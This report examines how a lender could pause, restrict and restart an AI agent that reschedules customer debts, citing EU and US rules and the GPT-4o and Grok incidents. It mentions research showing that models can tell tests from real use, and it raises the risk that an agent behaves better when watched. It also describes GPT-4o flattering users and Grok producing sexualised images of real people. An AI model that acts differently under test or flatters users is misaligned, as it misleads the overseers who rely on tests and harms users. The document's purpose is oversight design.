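A scorecard gives an application the same score whether the applicant is real or invented by a validator, but a language model may respond differently if something in the conversation suggests a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given a random test and a random real case, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for chance.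 Models have improved a great deal since then.

A good test result is weaker evidence about an agent than a good back-test is about a scorecard, because an agent may be able to recognise a test. That ability does not mean the agent behaves worse outside tests, but the lender needs evidence from real cases and should investigate if the agent makes more mistakes with customers than it made in testing.

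### A rollback and a restriction by developers

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, is unusually well documented. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, describes an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI released it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from users' complaints and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, a step much like an in-model adjustment. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults.

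The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI gave up very little by returning to the previous model, which hundreds of millions of people had been using a week earlier. The company could have acted sooner. Before the release, some expert testers had thought that the new model felt slightly off, but its measured results and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers were in a similar position to the loan officer who heard about the wage scheme in March 2020, except that they could not point to a fact that others could verify.

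An intervention in January 2026 was slower and less complete. From late December, users of the social network X had been asking Grok, a chatbot from X's owner xAI, to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images. Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January the company limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X's safety team announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

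That was a restriction, and its only fallback was to refuse the request. It took about three weeks, and the main step came after public anger and pressure from regulators. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still produced sexualised images of people even though the reporters had told it that those people did not consent. A ban on one type of output depends on recognising every request for it, whereas OpenAI could restore a complete earlier version.

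### The law in December 2026

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that the system must halt "in a safe state". For the repayment agent, that should mean no customer is left with a new plan only half set up.

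Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that only reschedules existing debts.

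The new regulation also largely exempts older systems. If a private lender's agent is in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. The lender and its regulator may disagree about whether switching to the supplier's newest model counts as a significant change.

The delay came partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. The others were still in development, so providers had little official detail on what makes a good stop button.

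Article 14 requires that people be able to stop a system, and Article 26 sets out when they must do so. According to RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from Austria's communications regulator, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act. That definition covers health, safety and fundamental rights, so a fault that only costs the lender money would not count. The organisation must also inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay", according to the text of the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This duty also starts in December 2027 for Annex III systems. Neither article requires the organisation to have a fallback.

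US banks have less specific guidance. The Federal Reserve left generative AI and agents out of SR 26-2 because they were "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. The OCC announced that the three federal agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

Supervisors have since become more active. By June they were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Later that month a group of attorneys general pressed Congress to reverse the federal agencies' exclusion of AI agents from their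 guidance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. They also reported that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

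Unlike the US agencies, the Monetary Authority of Singapore expressly included generative AI and agents in the guidelines on AI risk that it proposed for all financial institutions in November 2025.

The EU already has a stricter rule for automated trading. Since January 2018, investment firms that trade by algorithm have had to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality"). Their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds. A firm still has to deal with the trades it has already made.

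Many firms seem unprepared. In a LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of finance professionals said they had no operational governance framework for agents. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not represent the industry. The researchers also examined official filings by 75 large US money managers that disclosed AI use, and only 24 reported a formal governance policy.

### A pause procedure for the repayment agent

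The lender should write its procedure before unemployment rises. In the table below, "banking evidence" means banks' experience since 2020 or research on lenders' decisions supports the rule. "Judgement" means the rule is plausible but untested in a case like this. The exact numbers are all judgement, and another lender would need different ones.

| Step | The lender's rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
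| Permanent limits | The agent can't contact credit bureaus, debt collectors or anyone else outside the lender except the customer | Judgement |
| Trigger for a restriction | Requests stay above 1,000 a day for two days, or unemployment rises by 0.5 points within three months | Banking evidence |
| Trigger for a pause | At least 8 of 100 randomly chosen plans are wrong, or the agent sends one customer's data to another | Banking evidence for checking a sample, judgement for the rest |
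| Automatic stop | The agent changes more than 300 plans in an hour | Judgement |
| Authority | The duty manager, the on-call engineer or the head of customer care can pause the agent alone | Judgement |
| Actions half done | Staff complete or correct every accepted plan on the same day | Judgement |
| Fallback | Anyone who asks can skip one month's payment, and 20 trained staff handle urgent cases | Banking evidence for the skipped payment, judgement for the staffing |
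| Log | The lender keeps the agent's proposal, the final plan and the reasons for the pause | Banking evidence |
| Expiry | A committee must make a new decision within five working days | Banking evidence |
| Restart | The agent makes no serious error in 300 real cases that staff decide | Banking evidence for the parallel run, judgement for the number |

Official unemployment figures arrive too late to be the only trigger for restricting the agent. In Britain they cover a three-month period and come out about six weeks after it ends. Requests for help rise within days. Either signal leads to a restriction rather than a pause, because a surge in unemployment shows that conditions are outside the agent's operating boundary but doesn't show that the agent is making mistakes. Under the restriction, the agent can still grant relief for up to three months, and staff decide on anything longer.

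The lender pauses the agent when there is evidence of actual mistakes. Each day, reviewers compare 100 of the agent's plans with the customer's income, debts and own account of events. They check whether the customer can afford the plan and whether the agent described it accurately. This lets them catch an error, such as an extra zero in an instalment, without waiting a year for defaults. A plan that looks affordable today can still fail in six months, so the lender also needs to track missed payments.

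Any of the three named people can pause the agent at any hour without permission. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that overseers need real authority to challenge an AI system, and a manager who needs a director's approval at midnight doesn't have that authority. Restarting the agent takes two people from different departments, one of whom does not run it. The hospital committee in Michigan acted within weeks, which was quick for a sepsis alarm but would be too slow for an agent that acts on its own.

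**Half-finished actions.** Suppose the duty manager pauses the agent at noon with 90 cases open. In ten, the customer has accepted a plan and the agent has changed the loan record but not the direct debit. Staff deal with these first, in order of the next payment date, so that nobody pays the old amount after receiving a letter about the new one. Another 30 customers have an offer they haven't answered, and staff check each offer before it can take effect. The remaining 50 are still in conversation, and the lender tells them in the chat window about the skipped payment and how to reach a person. The lender waives late fees for all 90.

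If an accepted plan is wrong in the customer's favour, the lender may still have to honour it. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a Canadian tribunal's ruling that Air Canada was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a lender that plans to blame its AI agent is taking a risk.

At half an hour a case, 20 staff can handle 280 cases a day, leaving 1,220 of the 1,500 customers without an individual decision. As a fallback, those customers can use a simple web form to skip one month's payment without a mark on their credit record. Lenders did something similar in 2020 when they granted payment holidays without assessing every borrower. If the average instalment is £250, five days of this would delay about £1.5m of payments. If customers never repay 2% of that, the lender loses about £30,000.

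The lender should test this arrangement twice a year by switching off the agent for a tenth of its customers for a day. It should also send 5% of ordinary cases (25 a day) to the 20 staff so that each keeps some practice.

Besides the agent's proposal and the final decision, the log should record the version of the supplier's model, the instructions the lender gave the agent, each action and its time, the reading that triggered the pause, and the list of open cases. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

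A pause should not end automatically, as an overlay can. If it did and the committee forgot to meet, the lender would restart a possibly faulty agent without anyone deciding to. After five working days, the agent should stay off while the question goes to the chief risk officer, who must approve a restart, a restriction or an extension for a stated reason. After 20 working days, the lender should either commit money to repairing the agent or withdraw it.

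**Restarting.** During the pause, the agent keeps proposing plans for real customers, but no one acts on them. Staff decide the same cases without seeing the agent's proposals, and a reviewer then compares the two plans for each case without knowing which is which. If the agent made serious errors in 1% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 cases. At 280 cases a day, the comparison takes just over a day. All the cases must date from after the jump in unemployment, because good results from before it were achieved under different conditions.

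The agent then returns to a tenth of customers for two days, to half for another two, and finally to everyone. Reviewers continue to check 100 plans a day. If the error rate is clearly higher than in the comparison, they pause the agent again. These checks also give some protection against a system that behaves better when there are signs that its proposals have no effect.

### The case against easy pausing

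Pausing can hurt the people it is meant to protect. A customer who loses her job on Friday and has a payment due on Monday may prefer a slightly wrong plan to no plan. If the lender had only its 20 staff and no skipped-payment rule, about 6,100 customers would go without help during a five-day pause. Some would miss a payment, pay a fee and find it harder to borrow elsewhere.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users were attached to the old model, some relying on it for emotional support, and they protested. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. GPT-5 was more capable by most measures, so it had looked like a good fallback to the company. A lender should ask its customers what they would lose in a switch to a fallback, because average quality doesn't show this.

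False alarms are a second cost. Suppose 2% of the agent's plans are normally wrong, and a real failure raises this to 10%. With a sample of 100 plans a day and 250 working days a year, the choice of trigger has these effects:

| Trigger for a pause | False alarms when the agent is working normally | Chance of catching a real failure on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong plans | About 13 a year | 98% |
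| 8 wrong plans | About one every four years | 79% |

With the lower trigger, the lender would pause an agent that is working properly about once a month. Staff would soon expect every alarm to be false, as nurses may do when a sepsis alarm sounds too often. With the higher trigger, the lender would miss about one failure in five on the first day but catch 96% by the end of the second. At 1,500 plans a day and a 10% error rate, each extra day means about 150 wrong plans, most of which staff can correct before the next payment. That delay seems acceptable for ordinary mistakes, but it would not be for disclosures of personal data, so a single disclosure triggers a pause.

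Managers may also pause the agent too readily to avoid blame. If it harms 150 customers, people will ask why the duty manager left it running, whereas nobody may connect her decision to pause it with the payments missed by thousands of people left waiting needlessly. A manager whose bonus depends on how many cases the agent closes faces the opposite pressure. The lender can reduce both pressures by recording the harm from each pause as carefully as the harm from the agent, including how many customers gave up waiting and how many missed a payment.

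These objections are strongest when the fallback is poor. With the skipped-payment rule, an unnecessary five-day pause costs the lender about £30,000 and delays some customers. Leaving a broken agent running for the same five days costs £150,000, assuming 150 wrong plans a day at £200 each. On those figures, a pause is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds about 20%, so the lender should not pause on a vague suspicion.
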